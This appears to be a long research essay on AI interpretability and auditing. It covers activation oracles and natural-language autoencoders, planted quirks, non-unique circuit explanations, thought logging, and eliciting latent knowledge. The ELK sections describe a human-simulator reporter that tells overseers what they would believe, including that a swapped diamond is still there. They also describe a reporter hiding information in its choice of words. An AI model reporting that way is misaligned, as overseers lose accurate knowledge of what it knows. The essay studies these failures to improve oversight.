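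Some of the earlier failures may have come from giving oracles too few activations. In one test, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. Although 2.10 is still a low score, it was higher than that of an ordinary copy of the same model that read the full text, so the activations seem to have provided useful information beyond the text.

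Bazzani and Mossing made a similar comparison for NLAs. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, a book's period or a writer's native language, using either the text or NLA descriptions of its own activations. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the questions. This suggests that the model's activations contained facts it couldn't report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either the text or the descriptions. An auditor with a stronger model may therefore not need the NLA, but somebody auditing the strongest model available won't have that option.

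As training continued, Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs got worse at dating old books and naming maths methods, but kept getting better at finding secret words and artificially injected concepts. Their ability to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer barely changed. A developer who used the secret-word game to decide when to stop training would therefore continue past the best point for tasks like dating books.

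### From planted quirks to ordinary behaviour

Goals that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find than planted ones. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested part of this concern in *The Model Organism Lottery* by planting the same quirks in different ways. They built 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. So if a quirk was easier to find in one model than in another, the reason was unlikely to be that the model showed it more often.

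The training method greatly affected how often the quirk was found. An auditor using an activation oracle identified it about 41% of the time on average. This fell to about 11% when the researchers instead trained the quirk in during one of the original model's own training stages, which is closer to how a real problem might arise. In new models trained on the quirky models' answers, the auditor identified the quirk only about 16% of the time, although the new models showed it about as often as the quirky ones did.

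Szablewski and colleagues suggest that planted quirks are easy to find partly because researchers plant them with unnatural training texts, which leave traces in the activations. The oracle also had an advantage because it received the difference between the quirky model's activations and the original's. Auditors of a new commercial model often have no clean version to compare it with. The models tested had only about a billion weights each, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones. They do show that a tool's score can depend heavily on how the secret was planted.

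Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations instead of planting quirks, and found its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining code that included a function called randomNum(max, min). Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" had caused the error. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30.

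They collected 1,294 claims like this about Gemma, each stating that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. About half were true. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each conversation and estimated how likely the claim was to be true, either from the text alone or with the help of an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for a second target model, when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and with more or fewer uses of each tool. All four researchers had helped to develop oracles or NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want this outcome.

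Their explanation is that a planted secret looks out of place. If a description mentions gold when nobody in the conversation has, the auditor has a clue. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know which part of the prompt mattered. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit would change, but they described the feature as the cause for only 0.6% of the claims where it was.

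The test has its own bias, because it includes only behaviour that somebody can explain by editing a prompt. A goal learned in training might not depend on any particular words. Such a goal would be absent from the prompt, like a planted secret, and would have left few obvious traces, like the submarine quirks in the harder-to-read models. Neither experiment measures how well the tools would find it. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their test is only a stand-in for the cases auditors care about most, but they consider failing it a bad sign for those cases.

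The clearest success with a problem that nobody planted is still the discovery that faulty training data made Opus 4.6 answer in Russian. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the NLA was necessary even there. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models, without giving the cause, and asked each for its five best explanations. Opus 4.1 put the faulty data first in 9 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in 3 of 10. The researchers already knew the cause when they wrote their descriptions, which may have made it easier to guess. An investigator would also still have to work out which of the five guesses was right, whereas early references to Russian in the NLA's descriptions gave the original team a reason to check the training data first.

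## Whether a complete record settles what a model is thinking

Each method described so far gives an observer part of the evidence about a model. Someone with every weight, every activation on every prompt, and unlimited time for experiments might still not arrive at a single account of the model's thinking. Engineers already have records this complete for some computer chips, and in 2017 two researchers used one of these records to test neuroscientists' methods for studying brains.

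### A chip with nothing hidden

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studies the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and record every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers or does arithmetic on them, and a good method of analysis should recover some of this from the recordings.

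In one experiment, they jammed each transistor on in turn and checked whether each of the three games could still draw its first frame. Jamming made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped exactly one game for 186. No part of the chip is devoted to Donkey Kong, one of the games. The transistors do small general jobs, such as one step of an addition, and a game presumably fails if it needs the jammed transistor's job while starting up. But a neuroscientist with similar results from a brain might conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors".

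Other methods were misleading too. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it. A statistical summary of the whole chip did reveal its clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. Both are real, but finding them explains very little about how the chip computes.

Jonas and Kording suggest fixing this by controlling what the chip does during the experiment. For example, a one-bit adder adds two digits that are each 0 or 1, and has one output wire for the ones and another for the twos. If we force the twos wire on, 0 + 0 gives 2, 0 + 1 gives 3, and 1 + 1 still gives 2. Someone could work out what the wire does from those results, but not from Donkey Kong failing to start.

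Researchers can run experiments like this on a language model, because they choose the prompt and can replace an activation instead of destroying it. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, which is much more informative than making the model fail. So the chip study is a warning about careless experiments more than about complete records. But unlike the chip, a trained network has no known design, and several explanations of it might pass even a careful test.

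### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such explanations in a network small enough to search thoroughly. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, whose output is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still give all the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. Then they tried to label every unit in a circuit consistently as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had about 536 valid sets of labels on average, or more than 45,000 in total. This is partly because a gate is either on or off, while a unit's activation can take many values. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is, and 2 when both are. The unit is an OR gate if we count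 both 1 and 2 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2.

The team also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that could be carrying out their steps. They tested each placement by intervention, copying activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checking that the output changed as it would under the algorithm. Both algorithms had placements that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

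A toy network shows how two algorithms can both pass. Its inputs, A and B, are each 0 or 1. The first layer has three units, which compute ReLU(A − B), ReLU(B − A) and ReLU(A + B − 1). The second layer has two units. One adds the three first-layer values, and the other copies the value of ReLU(A + B − 1). The output is the sum minus the copy, and we count an output of 1 or more as "on".

| Inputs on | Layer 1: only A | Layer 1: only B | Layer 1: both | Layer 2: at least one | Layer 2: both | Output |
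|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Here are two explanations of what the network does:

- It checks for "only A" and for "only B", and turns on if it finds either.
- It checks for "at least one" and for "both", and turns on if it finds the first without the second.

We can test the first explanation by running the network with both inputs on, but copying in the "only A" value from a run with just A on. If the explanation is right, the output should turn on. The second layer then holds 2 (1 + 0 + 1) and 1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1, as predicted. We can test the second explanation with the same inputs by replacing the second layer's "both" value with the 0 from the run with just A on. The output is 1 − 0 = 1, again as predicted. Every other swap of this kind also gives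 the predicted result.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting if they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour, or put the same algorithm in different places. These two conflict by that standard, but we could easily accept both, since one describes the first layer and the other describes the second. Some of the 45,000 explanations probably fit together in the same way, so the total overstates the disagreement. Two explanations are harder to reconcile when one treats a unit as an OR gate and the other treats it as an AND gate.

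The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are very large but also learn a huge variety of tasks, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger in them. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one in these experiments.

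### Matching any algorithm to a network

In a language model, a concept is often spread over many numbers in an activation. To test whether a model uses a particular algorithm, researchers therefore first convert the activation into new coordinates, in which a few numbers are supposed to stand for one of the algorithm's variables. They swap those numbers between two runs, convert back, and see whether the model's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what happens if this conversion can be any reversible function, however complicated.

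They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that does the task, under these conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

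The second condition is the injectivity that Nikolaou and colleagues proved for idealised language models, meaning that every input produces a distinct activation. The result holds because a complicated enough conversion can then identify the input from its activation, run the algorithm itself, and convert back to an activation that gives the right output.

The decoder described earlier, which rebuilds a prompt and counts its letters, is a simple example. A conversion could do the same and present the total as one of the model's variables, even though the model never counted anything. The conversion would have done the counting, just as the people who wrote Block's lookup table did the thinking behind its answers.

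Sutter and colleagues then tried this on language models from the Pythia family. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model must supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out whether the giver was the first or second person named, then picks the other. With a flexible conversion, the algorithm matched models with random weights 100% of the time, even though those models can't do the task. This goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

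The choice of conversion also affected where variables seemed to be. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, *linear* conversions, which only multiply and add, found the algorithm's variables easily in the early layers but much less easily in the third. With flexible conversions, this difference disappeared.

### Which conversions are fair

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear conversions. In the largest Pythia model tested, which has 410 million weights, the linear match improved roughly as the model learned the task and became nearly perfect only at the end of training, whereas the match using the most flexible conversion was nearly perfect at every stage.

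One reasonable argument for allowing only linear conversions is that attention and feed-forward blocks both start by multiplying the activation by a table of weights, so the next layer can easily pick out any variable that a linear conversion can find. But the model also applies nonlinear functions, and researchers have found concepts that it doesn't seem to store linearly. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them to favour linear conversions, but that they can't formally justify the preference. Even a linear conversion sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so the conversion may have learned part of the task itself.

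Another test is whether a conversion works on new examples. The flexible conversions did badly on sentences with names they hadn't seen in training, which suggests that they had partly memorised the training names. This test rules out some bad conversions, but it would not rule out the letter counter, which works on any text.

Researchers can also try the same conversion on an untrained network, much as Hewitt and Liang tested probes on random labels. If it does just as well there, its success is no evidence of what the trained model has learned. The letter counter would fail this test, because it can count letters in an untrained model's activations too.

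These checks exclude explanations in which the conversion itself performs the computation, but more than one explanation may remain. For example, neither of the two explanations of the toy XOR network needs a conversion, because each of their variables is a single unit.

### Quine's rabbit and Lewis's Karl

Philosophers made a similar argument about people before anyone applied it to language models. In *Word and Object* (1960), W.V. Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate an unknown language. A speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, so the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "attached part of a rabbit" fits the same occasions, because wherever there is a rabbit, there are attached parts of one. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but they would first have to translate "same". If they translate it as "part of the same animal as",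 then "attached part of a rabbit" still fits.

Quine concluded that two translations of a whole language could fit everything its speakers would ever say and still conflict. He also thought that no further fact would make one of them right. This second claim is much stronger than saying we could never find out which is right.

Quine's linguist could observe only behaviour. Donald Davidson, who named the project *radical interpretation* in 1973, also started from behaviour but wanted to recover beliefs and desires as well as meanings. He assumed that speakers are mostly right about the world, because otherwise an interpreter could explain any remark by attributing strange enough beliefs to the speaker.

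David Lewis's version comes closest to the case of a complete record. Chalmers (2025) recounts in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Lewis imagined we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, and asked how to get from there to what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis proposed looking for the interpretation that best satisfies certain constraints. For example, Karl's actions should make sense given his beliefs and desires, and his beliefs should make sense given what he has seen. Lewis thought that if two very different interpretations ever satisfied all our constraints perfectly, this would only prove that we had not yet found all the constraints.

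Someone who agrees with Quine can reply that a new constraint may reflect what we find natural more than it reflects facts about Karl. The same question comes up with linear conversions. The argument from the next layer's first multiplication is persuasive because it rests on a fact about how the model works. A preference for simple explanations would need similar support.

### A log of beliefs and goals

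Chalmers wants to apply Lewis's project to AI. Researchers turned from word lists to sentences because a list doesn't show how concepts relate, but Chalmers argues that even a complete statement isn't enough to tell what a model is thinking. A model that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have one as its goal. Philosophers call a belief, desire or similar state directed at a statement a *propositional attitude*. Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, a system that would record a model's propositional attitudes over time.

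In Chalmers's chess example, the log records that the system's goal is to win, that it gives a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to f8, and that it therefore makes the move. No log could include everything, because someone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only the active or most important states.

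Suppose that draws are impossible and that the chess system has one other move available, with a 0.5 probability of winning. In a second log, the system could want to lose, and assign the queen move a 0.2 probability of winning and the other move 0.5. The system would play the queen move under either log, so we can't choose between the logs by looking at the move.

Chalmers describes two principles that would help. Many theories hold that what a state represents depends on the information it carries (what it correlates with in the world) and on its use (what it causes the system to do). In the chess example, we could check whether the number labeled as the probability of winning in the first log has usually been high before the system won. If so, the second log implies that the system is wrong about chess nearly all the time, which Davidson's assumption would rule out.

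An experiment with the board game Othello, which Chalmers discusses, satisfied both principles. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on moves from the game, then trained probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. When they changed the activation pattern for one square from black to white, the network's moves suited the new board. It's hard to describe this network without saying it keeps track of the board.

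Chalmers thinks that a complete theory of this kind is a long way off, and he expects thought logging to take decades. Even with such a theory, a record of every weight and activation might not be enough. Many philosophers agree with Hilary Putnam that what a person means by a word depends partly on the person's surroundings. On a planet where the clear liquid in the rivers had a different chemical make-up, someone physically just like you would not mean water by "water". If they are right, the contents of a model's states may depend on what it has been connected to, including through its training data, which a list of activations does not include. Chalmers replies that the record could include the surroundings, or that a description such as "the clear liquid around here" would usually be enough.

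One objection to the whole project is that AI systems have no minds and so no beliefs. Chalmers avoids this objection by using terms like "belief" in a weaker sense. In this sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70, whether or not it has a mind.

### Concepts with no human equivalent

Any log in English relies on English having words for the model's concepts. In a network trained on Othello games, a small mismatch between the researchers' concepts and the network's was easy to fix. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in 2023 that linear probes work well when trained to detect whether a tile belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black. The network represented tiles as "mine" or "yours", which people easily understand.

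A larger mismatch may still be harmless if we can calculate the human concept from the model's concepts. A security system might record what is at every point in space but have no concept of a diamond being "in the robber's bag". We could still work out whether the diamond is there by checking whether its coordinates are inside the bag.

The right approach is much less clear if no such calculation exists. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the AI's picture of the world. Chalmers suggests inventing new notation for statements that our language can't express, though he accepts that it might capture them imperfectly. An observer could also describe an unfamiliar state by its causes and effects, without naming it. That description might be enough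 to predict the model's behaviour, but it would not translate the state into our language.

### Two reporters and a diamond

Even when the concepts match, training a model to report what it represents can go wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a complicated series of actions. If a thief is going to tamper with the camera, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering to forecast the video correctly. The designers add a second part, the reporter, which takes the predictor's internal states as input and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

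People train the reporter on cases they can check. It could learn to be what Christiano and colleagues call a *direct translator*, which translates the predictor's internal states into answers. Or it could learn to be what they call a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? |
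|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A clumsy thief holds up a photo of it | A hand and a photo | No | No |
| An expert swaps it for a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters agree on the first three cases, which people can check. They disagree only on the fourth, which the owner most needs to know about. Training also favours the simulator when the people labelling the data make mistakes. If they label 1,000 videos and get 10 wrong, a perfect translator matches 990 of the labels and a perfect simulator matches all 1,000.

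Friedl and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They call an answer *honest* if it is the one that the AI's own picture of the world makes most probable. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that the evaluator's judgement is right in every training case, but would be wrong in some case outside training.
2. A capable agent that gives the answer the evaluator would believe gets full marks throughout training.
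3. A training method that judges only behaviour, and has no preference among agents that do equally well, may therefore produce this agent.
4. Outside training, the agent will repeat the evaluator's mistakes even when it has better information.

So perfect feedback can't guarantee honesty. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is, and it doesn't cover methods that favour the translator for some other reason. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, held a contest to find such methods. Its *ELK prize results* sorts most of the 197 proposals into a few families and describes a way each family could fail.

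| Proposal | How a human simulator could still win |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | It hides useful information in its choice of words, or in answers that people can't check |
| Penalise answers that change a lot when the predictor's state changes a little | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change with a large effect |
| Penalise using many of the predictor's activations | It can sometimes take fewer activations to work out what a person will believe than to work out the truth |
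| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The most efficient compression may itself be based on what a person would believe |

The organisation wanted a method that works in the worst case, so one imagined failure was enough to reject a proposal. Some of these failures might be rare in practice, and several depend on extra pessimistic assumptions, according to the results. A developer who only wanted to improve the odds of success might still use some of the proposals.

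Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback during training. The theorem would then no longer apply, because the training would not depend only on behaviour. But someone would have to decide which reading of the predictor's activations to reward, and an unrestricted search for readings has the problem that Sutter and colleagues found. Tests like the Othello experiment could help by changing what the predictor represents about the diamond and checking whether its forecasts change to match.

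### Whether we need a single account

Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation may not need to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different underlying quantities but give identical predictions, and they don't have to choose between them. An explanation of a network may likewise be good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does. Chalmers similarly expects most things to have several useful explanations.

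This is a good reply to many of the problems in this section, including Quine's, since a linguist who wants to find a rabbit can use either translation of "gavagai".

Explanations that predict the same answers can still differ in how useful they are for control. If an engineer wants the toy XOR network to turn on when both inputs are on, they could use the second explanation and try removing the second layer's "both" unit. This works because the output is then "at least one". The first explanation doesn't include that unit.

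The reply is weakest when the explanations give different answers about an important case that nobody can check. The two versions of mechanics predict the same results for every possible experiment, but the translator and the simulator give the same answers only about videos that people can judge. After an expert thief has been in the vault, they give different answers about whether the diamond is still there.
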